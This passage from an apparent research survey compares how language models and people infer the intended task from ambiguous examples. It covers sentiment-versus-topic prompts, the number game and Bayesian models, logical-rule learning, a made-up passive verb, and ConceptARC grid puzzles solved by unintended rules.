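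The design may have favoured the dataset's labels, because the experimenters always used 1 for positive reviews, for sentences that follow and for the answer yes. A model that associates 1 with "positive" or "yes" would have had a small hint about the task. AmbiBench avoids this problem by assigning X and Y at random.

### Preference or inability

A model can follow a feature only if it can detect that feature. Suppose davinci took an inference prompt to be about whether one sentence follows from another, but couldn't tell when one did. Its answers would be close to random, or would depend on something easier to detect, and its score would look like a weak preference or a preference for the other feature.

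Si and colleagues' second experiment helps separate these explanations. They tried four ways of steering each model towards a chosen feature: an instruction that described it, label words that hinted at it, a one-line explanation after each example, and disambiguating examples in place of half the original ones. If a model reliably follows a feature when steered towards it, then it can detect that feature, and the first experiment probably measured a real preference.

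On question answering, davinci passed this check reasonably well. On average, it followed the dataset's answers 38% of the time when the labels were 1 and 0, and 69% when they were "yes" and "no". On inference, its average never exceeded 53%, even when eight of the 16 examples fit only the dataset's label. Davinci may therefore have used genre and shared words on inference because it couldn't do the intended task. Text-davinci-002 averaged 81% on inference when the instruction described the task, so the two models differed in ability as well as preference.

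Toxicity has a similar problem. None of the four methods got either model to agree with the dataset's toxicity label more than about 61% of the time. When explanations were used to steer text-davinci-002 towards the other features, it followed them 86% of the time on average. The even results in the first experiment are weak evidence that the models had no preference, because they may partly reflect the models' difficulty in reproducing that dataset's judgements of toxicity.

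### How firmly a model holds its default

The steering results also show that two defaults can look similarly strong but differ greatly in how easy they are to change. Without steering, text-davinci-002 preferred sentiment to topic on 92% of items and sentiment to punctuation on 99%. Telling it to sort by topic raised the share of items it sorted that way from 8% to 99%, but telling it to sort by the final punctuation mark raised the share from 1% to only about 15%.

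Examples were even less effective for punctuation. The experimenters replaced half of the 16 examples, so that eight contradicted the sentiment rule and all 16 fit the punctuation rule. An ideal learner choosing between the two rules needs only one contradicting example, but text-davinci-002 still sorted by sentiment 98% of the time. Explanations such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1" worked better, but even with them the model sorted by punctuation only half the time.

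Davinci responded differently. Instructions barely affected it, and an instruction to sort by topic lowered the rate at which it did so from 44% to 22%. Disambiguating examples raised that rate to almost 100%. Across all the features that competed with sentiment, disambiguating examples led davinci to follow the competing feature 54% of the time on average, compared with 40% for text-davinci-002.

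On AmbiBench, text-davinci-002 learned from examples much better than davinci did. This may be because AmbiBench sets two simple features against each other and text-davinci-002 had no strong preference for either, whereas learning the punctuation rule on the reviews meant no longer classifying by sentiment. If so, a model's skill at finding a task from examples is partly separate from how readily it abandons a default, and a benchmark with neutral features mainly measures the skill.

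### Whose default it was

Si and colleagues call sentiment, toxicity and the other dataset labels "default features", meaning only that the datasets came with those labels. They had no human participants, so their results show how often a model's default reading matches the task a dataset's creators had in mind. This is closer to testing whether a model finds the intended task than whether it reads a prompt as people do.

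The two may often coincide, since people who build datasets choose tasks that other people find natural. But when a prompt has 16 reviews, and every review labelled 1 is about a film and every one labelled 0 is about a restaurant, some readers might well notice the topic before the sentiment. In that case, davinci's near-even split would match people better than text-davinci-002's strong preference for sentiment, even though text-davinci-002 looks better aligned on Si and colleagues' measure. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have included similar tasks, in which case text-davinci-002's preference would partly reflect familiarity with the datasets.

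No published experiment appears to have given people these prompts or others with the same pairs of features. The nearest human evidence is *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to Webson and Pavlick's work on irrelevant instructions. It questioned the assumption that people would do badly with such instructions, and found that people reliably ignored them and, like models, still performed well. This suggests that people can often recognise the expected task without help from the instruction, but it doesn't show which of two equally good features they would choose.

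*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that nearly all human participants generalised a pattern based on the form of active and passive sentences, in clear contrast to language models. The experimenters acknowledge that participants may have treated the experiment as a game about language. AmbiBench's participants, who were told to continue a pattern, may have done the same. The result makes a near-universal human default on negation more plausible, but the active-passive pattern is too different from negation to confirm it.

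Experiments on newer models also tend to use the original task as the reference. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tests five models as data-science agents, which write and run code to build a predictive model. It contains 112 tasks, each in an ambiguous and a fully specified version. The ambiguous version leaves unclear either what the agent should predict or how to judge the predictions. Comparing an agent's results on the two versions can show how much the missing information matters. To learn whether the agent filled the gap as a person would, the experimenters would also have to give the ambiguous version to data scientists.

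### A default that depends on a name

A model's default can also change with the item itself. Tamkin and colleagues imagine an employee who uses text-davinci-002 to write commands that create storage on Amazon's cloud service. The prompt has two examples, one for Sato Tamotsu and one for Yuki Hashimoto, and both commands put the storage on servers in the same Japanese region. The employee then asks for storage for someone without a Japanese name, such as Margaret Richards. The examples don't show whether the company uses the Japanese region for everyone or chooses a region to suit each person.

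The experimenters tried ten White American names, ten Greek names and ten Indian names. The model sometimes replaced the Japanese region with another, usually one in the United States or Europe, and did so far more often for the White American names than for the Greek or Indian ones. An average over all 30 names would hide this difference. The model also applied the name-based rule inconsistently, since applying it consistently would have moved the storage just as often for the Greek and Indian names.

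In slides about the same research, Tamkin gives a similar case in which an Indian name did change the location. The example placed a server for Amy in the USA, and GPT-3 then placed one for Nikhil in India. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a name's effect also depends on the examples.

One more example corrected the storage commands. When the experimenters added a request with a name of the same national origin and the Japanese region, text-davinci-002 handled other names of that origin almost perfectly. The same model kept sorting reviews by sentiment even after eight examples had contradicted that rule. Its preference about regions was easy to change, but the employee would first have to notice the problem, which Tamkin and colleagues say could be very difficult in practice because real commands can be long and the region is only one of many settings.

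## Generalizing from a few examples: numbers and logical rules

AmbiBench and the experiments by Si and colleagues each test a choice between two rules. A few examples usually fit many more rules than that, and people then judge how likely each new item is to belong with the examples. Psychologists study such judgements with the number game, which Joshua Tenenbaum described in 1999. Participants see one or more numbers that fit a hidden concept and judge which other numbers from 1 to 100 also fit it.

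If the only example is 16, the concept could be square numbers, powers of two, even numbers or numbers ending in 6, as Ellis points out in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023). Tenenbaum's eight participants considered 64 about 50% likely to belong with 16. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were almost certain that the other powers of two belonged, and thought 24 was possible and 23 extremely unlikely.

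The experimenter may have drawn the examples from a particular concept, but participants can't know which one, and the experimenter doesn't score their answers against it. The number game therefore shows which concepts people assume by default and how much they disagree, not how accurately they perform an intended task.

### The Bayesian model and the size principle

Tenenbaum explained these judgements with a Bayesian model, which assigns a probability to each candidate concept and updates it as examples arrive. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used a version made up of a prior, a likelihood and a step that averages over concepts.

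The prior, P(h), is the probability of a concept h before any examples are seen. The candidate concepts include mathematical rules (such as even numbers, multiples and primes) and every interval between 1 and 100 (such as 20 to 30). The rule bias, a parameter λ, is the share of the prior that goes to the mathematical rules. The remaining 1 − λ is split among the intervals.

The likelihood, P(X | h), is the probability of seeing the examples X if h is the right concept. The model assumes that someone picked the n examples at random from the |h| numbers in the concept. If all the examples belong to h, then

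P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ,

and otherwise the likelihood is 0. This formula favours small concepts, which psychologists call the size principle. For example, suppose that the examples are 2 and 8. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and fifty even numbers up to 100, so the likelihood ratio between the two concepts is

(1/6)² ÷ (1/50)² = (50/6)² ≈ 69.

Even numbers and powers of two both include 2 and 8, but if the concept were even numbers, it would be quite a coincidence for both examples to be powers of two. The likelihood ratio favoring powers of two grows quickly with more examples, from about 8 after the single example 8 to about 579 after 2, 8 and 32.

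Bayes' rule then combines the prior and the likelihood:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) P(h) ÷ Σ P(X | h′) P(h′),

where the sum covers all the candidate concepts h′. To judge a new number y, the model adds up the probabilities of every concept that contains it:

P(y | X) = Σ P(h | X), over all h that contain y.

This produces graded answers. For example, if the examples are 2 and 8, there might be only three candidates, all equally probable beforehand: powers of two, even numbers and the interval from 2 to 8. The interval contains seven numbers, so its likelihood is 1/49, close to the 1/36 for powers of two. The model then gives powers of two a probability of 57%, the interval 42% and even numbers 1%.

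| New number | Concepts that contain it | Probability that it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All three | 100% |
| 16 | Powers of two, even numbers | 58% |
| 6 | Interval, even numbers | 43% |
| 5 | Interval | 42% |
| 10 | Even numbers | 1% |

A learner who kept only the most probable concept would be certain that 16 belongs to it and that 5 and 6 do not. The full model has 5,050 intervals, so each has a much smaller prior probability than in this example.

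### People and o1-mini in the number game

Bazigaran and Sohn took their human data from a dataset that Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi released in 2016. It contains 255 sets of one to four examples, and at least nine people answered yes or no for each new number. Bazigaran and Sohn gave the same sets to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason. They asked about every number from 1 to 100 and repeated the procedure ten times, for a total of 255,000 answers. The prompt contained minimal instructions and encouraged a direct yes or no.

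They then compared both sets of answers with the Bayesian model using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They also tried variants of the model with one part removed or changed.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with a rule bias of 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
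| Rule bias and noise fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Most probable concept only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Concept with the highest likelihood only, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The baseline was closer to people than to o1-mini, partly because earlier researchers had developed it to describe people. But in the direct comparison, people's answers were also closer to the baseline's than to o1-mini's.

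Most of the difference came from sets with a single example. When people saw only 15, they accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of 5. O1-mini mostly accepted only the number it was given. Its answers moved towards the baseline with more examples, and with four they were about as close to the baseline as people's were.

The fitted rule bias was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, where 1 gives intervals no weight. By this measure, both relied mainly on mathematical rules, but people also used closeness. Given sets such as 10 and 3, people became gradually less willing to accept a number the further it was from the examples, while o1-mini showed no such gradient, which fits its rule bias of 1.

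Removing the size principle made the model much worse at describing o1-mini, but the result for people without it, 0.33, lies between the baseline and the fitted model. These data give little reason to think that people follow the size principle, even though it is the best-known part of Tenenbaum's explanation.

### Why o1-mini barely generalised from one example

Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that o1-mini relies on maximum likelihood, meaning it picks whichever concept makes the examples most probable and ignores the prior. The variant that works this way came closest to o1-mini, at 0.42. It fits the single-example sets because the intervals include single numbers, and the concept "only 15" gives the example 15 a likelihood of 1, compared with 1/20 for multiples of 5. A maximum-likelihood learner with these candidates would therefore never generalise from one example.

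But a model that answered "no" whenever it lacked proof would give the same answers. One example can't prove that 20 belongs with 15, and a prompt that asks for a direct yes or no doesn't allow "perhaps". The good fit is therefore weak evidence about how o1-mini reaches its answers. The fit is also hard to reconcile with the fitted rule bias, because a value of 1 rules out every interval, including "only 15". The fitted value presumably reflects the sets with two or more examples.

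The comparison is also between a group of people and repeated answers from one model. If three people in ten accept 20, the human average is 30%, but a model that considered 20 to be 30% likely might answer "no" all ten times. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *CogGym*, a collection of psychological experiments for testing models, that repeated answers from the same model vary very little, so they asked each model to state a distribution, which they could compare with the spread of human answers.

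This could explain part of o1-mini's apparent lack of gradation, but probably not all of it. Ellis tested GPT-4 on Tenenbaum's original data by measuring the model's probability of answering "yes", which can take any value from 0 to 1, and adjusted those probabilities to the scale of the human ratings. GPT-4's judgements were still "decidedly different from humans".

O1-mini was also the most systematic of the models Bazigaran and Sohn tested. DeepSeek-V3 mostly failed to generalise beyond the examples, a version of GPT-4o generalised somewhat, and the small Llama-3-8B sometimes accepted nearly every number. They measured the divergences and the rule bias only for o1-mini, and they call for testing newer models.

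### Learning a rule with feedback

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) judged language models much more favourably in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. The *Journal of Memory and Language* accepted their study for its February 2026 edition, according to The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds*.

They adapted an experiment that Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman published in 2016. Participants learned a made-up adjective, such as "wudsy", that described some objects but not others. The objects varied in size, colour and shape. Participants saw a set of one to five objects at a time, chose the ones they thought were wudsy, and then saw the correct answers. The experiment used 112 different rules for what the adjective meant. Each rule had a list of 25 sets, or about 75 objects, and about 22 people worked through each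 list.

The first few sets are consistent with many rules. In one sample prompt, a small blue rectangle and a medium green triangle fit the rule, while a large blue circle does not. The rule could be "not a circle" or "not large", and a large green triangle would fit the first but not the second. In this task, learners see the correct answers after every set and can discard wrong rules, whereas in the number game they would never find out which rule was right.

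Loo and colleagues described the objects in words and tested ten language models, including six base models. The table shows the accuracy of people and five of the models on the last quarter of each list. For 34 of the rules, the answer depends only on the object, as in "blue or small, but not both". For the other 78, it can depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object".

| Learner | Type | Rules about the object alone | Rules involving the set |
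|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-7b | Base | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Llama2-70b | Base | 91.6% | 74.0% |
| Llama2-70b-Chat | Post-trained | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Post-trained | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4 | Post-trained | 98.7% | 73.7% |

Gemma-7b was the most accurate model overall and did about as well as people. The two Llama models share the same pretraining, and the base version did better on both kinds of rule. But the prompts gave base models an advantage. Base models labelled one object at a time and could see the correct labels of earlier objects in the same set, whereas chat models and people had to label the whole set before seeing any answers. For example, if the rule is "the only blue object" and one object in the set is already labelled "True", every other object must be "False".

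High accuracy late in the list is also weak evidence of which rule a learner has found. With three sizes, three colours and three shapes, there are only 27 kinds of object. If each kind is equally common, then after n objects the probability that the next one is of a new kind is (26/27)ⁿ, or about 12% at the start of the last quarter and 6% at the end. If the rule depends only on the object itself, someone who memorised every label could therefore answer about 91% of the last quarter from memory. Guessing the rest would bring their accuracy to about 96%, which is higher than the human average.

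GPT-4's descriptions of its rules suggest something close to this. When Loo and colleagues asked it to state its rule before labelling each set, its labels followed the stated rule about 96% of the time. But for rules about the object alone, its final statement was equivalent to the true rule in only 44% of cases. It tended to combine the features of objects that had fitted so far. When the true rule was "blue or small", it gave "small (triangle or rectangle)", which matched 70% of the labels it had seen. People may do the same, but nobody knows. When the 2016 experimenters asked participants to describe their rules, the answers were much vaguer than the rules the participants seemed to be using.

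### Whether models make the same mistakes

Because different rules can produce the same accuracy, Loo and colleagues also compared the course of learning in people and the model. Feiman called this the "more interesting version of the question" in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026). For each object, the researchers compared the share of people who called it wudsy with the probability the model gave to "True". They measured the match with R², the squared correlation, which is 1 when the model's probabilities rise and fall exactly in line with the human shares.

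Gemma-7b as released had an R² of about 0.48. Loo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of it, adjusting about 2% of its parameters, and tested them on lists they had held back. A copy trained on the correct labels reached 0.58, and a copy trained on people's answers reached 0.85. The second copy matched people better than the best existing Bayesian models, whose parameters researchers had also fitted to human answers.

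Any two learners who find the right rule will agree on most objects, so the copy trained on correct labels is a useful control. It was right 93% of the time in the last quarter, yet it matched people far less well than the copy trained on human answers. The second copy must therefore have learned something specific to people, including some of their mistakes. Its accuracy often dropped at the same points as people's, and the 2016 experimenters had interpreted those points as moments when a new object contradicted the leading hypothesis.

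A model could also achieve this by memorising a separate trick for each rule. To check, Loo and colleagues trained another copy without 20 of the rules, and it matched people on those 20 about as well as the copy trained on all 112. But the tuned model behaved almost exactly like the original on rules about which shape had the majority or minority colour in a set, an idea that none of the 112 rules uses. Even training on the minority rule raised R² on the majority rule only from 0 to 0.22.

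The claim that language models fit people at least as well as Bayesian models is therefore true of a model trained on people's answers to closely related problems. This result is important for psychology, which aims to find a mechanism that can reproduce human learning. The 0.48 figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know how an ordinary model will read their examples.

The studies of logical rules agree more closely on R² than their conclusions suggest. Ellis reported that GPT-4 was well below human accuracy, with an R² of about 0.42. Loo and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached human-level accuracy on the same task in April 2024, which they attribute to a different prompt or to changes in the model. They hadn't saved the probabilities needed to calculate R², and when they reran the test in March 2025, GPT-4 had become less accurate. Its R² in that run was about 0.48, close to Gemma-7b's.

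### A made-up verb in the passive

*Examining form-based linguistic productivity*, the study of active and passive sentences mentioned earlier, also used examples that leave two generalisations open. People and models learned a made-up verb, "blork", from active sentences only. In the first experiment, white things always blorked red things:

- The egg has always blorked the tomato.
- It is the tomato that the egg has always blorked.

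A learner could conclude that the white thing goes directly before "has", or that the white thing does the blorking. All ten training patterns fit both rules. The second example rules out only the simpler rule that the white thing comes first. A passive sentence can show which rule a learner follows. Someone using the position rule would say "The egg has always been blorked by the tomato", while someone using the role rule would say "The tomato has always been blorked by the egg".

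*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* reports results for 40 people in each of two experiments. The second used sentences in which buildings "blorked" vehicles, "blork" being a made-up verb. People followed the role about as reliably in passive sentences as in active ones, but all the models did worse on the passives. A third experiment, run only on models, used sentences in which people blorked drinks, so that "blork" resembled "drink" or "sip". Some models then handled the passive well, which the experimenters take to mean that the models generalised by analogy with verbs they already knew.

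The procedure probably made the people look more uniform than they otherwise would have. The experimenters excluded 16 of 56 participants from the first experiment and 22 of 62 from the second, mostly because they hadn't learned the active pattern well enough. Before learning "blork", participants also practised with familiar verbs, including three passive sentences, which may have suggested to them that roles mattered. The models had no such practice, but they failed even though the experimenters had helped them somewhat by choosing training settings based on how well they worked on passive sentences.

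The models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and they learned the verb through fine-tuning instead of from examples in a prompt. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland gave people and fine-tuned models the same new material and found that people generalised robustly while the models largely failed to. The "blork" results may therefore reflect the effects of fine-tuning on a few sentences more than how a model would read the same sentences in a prompt.

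### Why the verdicts differ

Studies of the number game and of logical rules reached opposite main conclusions, but they differ in much more than subject matter. Training on human answers seems to explain much of this contrast.

| Task | Model | Trained on human answers? | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | o1-mini | No | Poor, especially after one example |
| Number game | GPT-4 | No | Poor |
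| Number game | Codex, combined with a Bayesian model | Yes, the prior only | Very close |
| Logical rules | GPT-4 | No | R² of 0.42 to 0.48 |
| Logical rules | Gemma-7b | No | R² of about 0.48 |
| Logical rules | Gemma-7b | Yes | R² of 0.85 |

The third row is Ellis's own system. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, proposed up to 100 concepts in plain English from the numbers. A program then worked out which numbers belonged to each concept and weighted the concepts by Bayes' rule. The system matched people's judgments reasonably well with an untrained prior and very closely once Ellis had fitted the prior to human ratings. So at least one language model could supply the concepts that people consider. GPT-4's direct answers seem to lack the human weighting of those concepts, which would also explain why training on human answers helped Gemma-7b so much.

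The choice of model probably matters less. O1-mini and GPT-4 both differed from people in the number game, and GPT-4 and Gemma-7b both matched people only moderately on the logical rules. These models are now old, but Wu and colleagues found a gap in newer models too. They ran 258 experiments on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, without training the models on the human answers. Larger and more recent models matched people better, but the best R² on text experiments was 0.59, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. The experiments cover many kinds of everyday reasoning, from physics to moral judgement, so the 0.59 is only a rough guide to how newer models would learn rules.

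The measures also penalise different errors. If a model's probabilities were half the human shares for every object, its R² would still be 1, because R² is unaffected by differences of scale. Bazigaran and Sohn's divergence compares whole distributions, and their main results compare o1-mini with a Bayesian model, not directly with people. Loo and colleagues treated the Bayesian model as a rival explanation of human behaviour, so in their study a language model could match people better by departing from it.

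The effect of feedback is harder to assess. On the logical rules, each set of answers eliminates some hypotheses, so learners who started with different preferences end up agreeing once they find the same rule. More examples had a similar effect in the number game, where o1-mini's disadvantage had disappeared by the fourth example. Both results would make sense if models differ from people mainly when there is little evidence, which is also when a prompt is most ambiguous. An R² that pools all 75 objects can't test this, because most of those objects come after the learner has seen dozens of answers. Loo and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could calculate the match separately for the first two or three sets. If untuned models match people much less well there than later in the list, the amount of evidence would explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.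 If they match people equally well from the start, the disagreement more likely comes from how models handle numbers.

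## The right answer from a different rule

People and a model can agree on an answer without agreeing on the task, because different rules often give the same answer. AmbiBench addresses this by using test items on which two rules disagree, but the experimenter must know the rules in advance. Another approach is to ask people and models to state the rule they used. Beger, Yi and colleagues did this with grid puzzles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved slightly more of the puzzles than people did, but it relied more often on rules that the puzzles' designers had not intended.

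### The grid puzzles

The puzzles come from ConceptARC, a benchmark that Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule transforms the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule from these examples alone and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has ten puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and each puzzle has three test grids. Beger and colleagues count each test grid as a task, for a total of 480.

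People saw the puzzles as images. The models received them as images or as text in which a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. The digits are arbitrary, so it shouldn't matter which colour has a higher number.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. One participant wrote almost exactly that, and so did Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, used the colour digits to break ties, and removed the first two, while o3 removed every shape of the smallest size. Beger and colleagues classified the participant's and Claude's rules as "correct-intended", Gemini's as "correct-unintended" because it works on all the examples, and o3's as "incorrect" because it does not.

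Two made-up grids show how these rules can agree and then come apart. Each contains three shapes.

| Cells in each shape, from top to bottom | Remove the top and bottom shapes | Remove the two smallest shapes | Remove every shape of the smallest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 4 | The 6-cell shape remains | The 6-cell shape remains | The 6-cell and 4-cell shapes remain |
| 6, 3, 4 | The 3-cell shape remains | The 6-cell shape remains | The 6-cell and 4-cell shapes remain |

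If the first grid were an example, it would rule out o3's rule but not Gemini's. The intended rule and Gemini's give different answers on the second grid. In the real puzzle, Gemini's answer was wrong, presumably because the two rules also gave different answers on the test grid.

In another puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent digits and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. For a row of colours coded 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5. For 5, 2, 8, the intended rule gives 2 and Claude's gives 5. Claude's rule gave the correct answer on the test grid, so an experimenter who looked only at the answer would have concluded that Claude had understood the puzzle.

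### How often the answer and the rule came apart

People solved 73.0% of the tasks. On text, with medium reasoning effort and no programming tools, o3 solved 77.1%, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. On images, no model reached 6% under the same conditions. Claude often wrote the right grid with extra brackets or the wrong separators, and it would have scored 72.5% on text if the experimenters had accepted those answers.

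The experimenters sorted the rules by hand. To compare all three models with people, they used runs in which the models could also write and run Python code. Access to Python changed the models' accuracies on text somewhat. The table covers only correct answers and shows which kind of rule accompanied them.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
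| People (images) | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3 (text) | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (text) | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (text) | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

An incorrect rule can still give the correct answer, because a rule that fails on one of the examples may work on the test grid. The combined share of unintended and incorrect rules is about 27% for o3 and Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

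The wrong answers show even more clearly how ambiguous the examples were. When o3's answer was wrong, its rule still fitted every example in 61.5% of cases (52.1% with an unintended rule and 9.4% with the intended one). Together with o3's accuracy of 75.6% in these runs, these figures imply that it stated a rule that fitted the examples on about 86% of all tasks, but the intended rule on only about 57%. When it stated an unintended rule, its answer was still correct about 55% of the time, so a single test grid failed to expose the unintended rule more often than not.

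The same calculation for all three models shows that accuracy can be a poor guide to which model found the intended rule.

| Model, with Python | Accuracy on text | Intended rule on text | Accuracy on images | Intended rule on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

On text, o3's accuracy was about 20 points higher than Claude's, though they stated the intended rule equally often. The gap arose because o3 got some grids right with unintended rules that happened to work, while Claude sometimes stated the intended rule and then produced a wrong or badly formatted grid. On images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, so their low accuracy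 there overstates how often they misread the task.

### Comparing the models with people

The gap between 7% for people and 27% for o3 is less certain than it looks, because the experimenters could not classify almost a fifth of the human rules for correct answers. In these cases, the participant gave no usable rule or wrote something too unclear. Excluding these cases raises the human figure to about 9%. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect rules, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since many were probably unclear descriptions of the intended rule, but the human share could still be well above 9%.

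The comparison is also limited because people's rules were available only for tasks they had solved. O3's unintended rules were much more common among its wrong answers than among its correct ones, and the same could be true of people. The data therefore support a comparison of how people and models reach correct answers, but not of how often they adopt an unintended rule overall.

The difference between images and text also matters. A person looking at a picture has no reason to rank red above blue, but a model given the colours as digits can easily rank 2 above 1. In one puzzle about "above and below", o3 told the two colours apart by which had the larger digit, which happened to work in both examples. People might use some of the same shortcuts if they saw digits, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues accept the point but reply that others had taken high scores on this same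 text format as evidence of humanlike reasoning. Their reply is a fair answer to those claims, but it doesn't establish that people and models would read the same prompt differently, because the people and models received different prompts.

When o3 saw the puzzles as images, 19.3% of its 140 correct answers came with an unintended rule, close to its rate on text. This suggests that the digits in the text version don't fully explain the unintended rules, although o3 could run image-processing code and may have turned the colours back into numbers. Gemini and Claude solved too few image puzzles for a useful comparison.

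In a preliminary test on puzzles from ARC, the larger benchmark on which ConceptARC is modelled, the experimenters replaced the digits with symbols such as "&" and "#". The accuracy of GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The experimenters suggest that the model had overfitted to the digits and may have been using numerical shortcuts. But a model could also do worse with symbols because it had trained on many ARC puzzles written in digits. The result shows that the format affects accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the model had been following unintended rules.

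Sorting the rules also required judgement. Four people independently classified 192 rules, and each pair agreed on 85% of them on average. That is good enough to trust a difference between 9% and 27%, but not a difference of a few points between models.

### Whether a stated rule is the rule in use

A model may state one rule and follow another. To check for this, Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with the grid the model produced, whether or not the grid was correct. When the tasks were presented as text, the rule described the grid in 98% of o3's answers, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's.

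If two rules both produce the correct grid, this check can't show which one the model followed. Wrong answers are more informative. O3 gave about 117 wrong answers in these runs and stated an unintended rule for about 61 of them. Its stated rule and its grid disagreed in at most nine or so of all 480 tasks, so at least 50 of those wrong grids matched the unintended rule. O3 would not have made those mistakes if it had been following the intended rule and merely describing it oddly.

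A model may state a different rule each time it attempts the same task. The experimenters gave each model 48 tasks three times. The share of rules in each category hardly changed between runs, but the rule for a given task fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. A model doesn't necessarily have one fixed reading of a task, so a single run can't show its default reading.

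A small test on AmbiBench shows a different gap between stating a rule and using one. Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 20 labelled sentences and asked them to name the withheld category. Both models sorted the sentences well, but they could often name the category only when it was religious leaders or proper nouns, and they struggled with the other four. One kind of mistake was to answer "animals" when the labels depended on whether the place was outdoors. The chance that both of those rules still fit after 20 examples is about one in 500,000, so the answer almost certainly contradicted the examples the model had just seen.

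This doesn't show that the models sorted the sentences by the wrong rule. They may have used a distinction they couldn't describe, as people often do with the grammar of their own language. The question was also confusing. Text-davinci-003 often replied that it couldn't answer without more context, so the experimenters changed the wording to ask for its "best guess". Some answers repeated that the category was withheld, which is a reasonable literal reading of the question. The test was small, with 10 answers per category for text-davinci-002 and 20 for text-davinci-003, and the experimenters did not ask people the same question.

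### Whether an unintended rule is an error

If a rule fits every example, it's hard to say what the solver did wrong. The examples in the shapes puzzle fit both Gemini's rule and the intended one, and the prompt contained no instruction to prefer position to size. Beger and colleagues agree that such rules are not incorrect, and describe them as mismatched with the rules the puzzle designers intended.

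One can still argue that the intended rule is better because it is simpler. François Chollet, who created ARC, assumed that if two combinations of basic concepts, such as objects and their positions, both fit, the simpler one is the better description. By that standard, "remove the top and bottom objects" is better than sorting by size and breaking ties by colour. But what counts as simple depends partly on the format. The top object is obvious in a picture, but a solver given rows of digits first has to work out which digits belong to the same object, whereas comparing two digits is easy.

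The standard also matters less if people already share a reading. At least one participant stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 tasks, and about 91% of the human rules that experimenters could classify were the intended ones. So the intended rule was usually the default reading among people who solved the puzzles. Someone who writes such a puzzle can reasonably expect another person to find that rule, and a model that finds a different one will sometimes surprise them, even if it has made no logical mistake.

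Some unintended rules would rarely give a wrong answer. In a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini's rule was to change certain cells if they touched an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. The experimenters classed this as unintended because it relies on connections between neighbouring cells instead of the idea of containment. But an area that connects to the edge without crossing an outline is outside that outline, so the two descriptions would usually give the same answer. The experimenters also classed Claude's rule for finding the bottom shape in a stack as unintended. That rule was to choose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. It would fail whenever the bottom shape was dense, so unlike Gemini's rule, it would often give wrong answers on new grids.

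Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether newer models use a rule consistently, which matters for this argument. If a model has merely adopted a different rule, its answers to other questions about the same puzzle should follow that rule too. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 400 puzzles in ARC's training set. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, the models had to:

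- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether new pairs of grids follow it;
- create a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58%. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since passing five tests is harder than passing one. For a more revealing check, the experimenters took programs that worked on a puzzle's examples and its original test grid, and compared them with the same model's wrong answers in three of the other tests. Only 21% of those wrong answers agreed with the program. A consistent but unintended rule could therefore explain at most about a fifth of them, assuming that the model kept to the rule in its program.

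That assumption may not hold. The experimenters ran each test in a separate conversation, so a model could have inferred one rule when it wrote the program and another when it judged the new pairs. The earlier models often changed rules between runs, so this probably explains some of the disagreement. No people took the same five tests, so we don't know how consistent human answers would have been.

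### Why one test item is weak evidence

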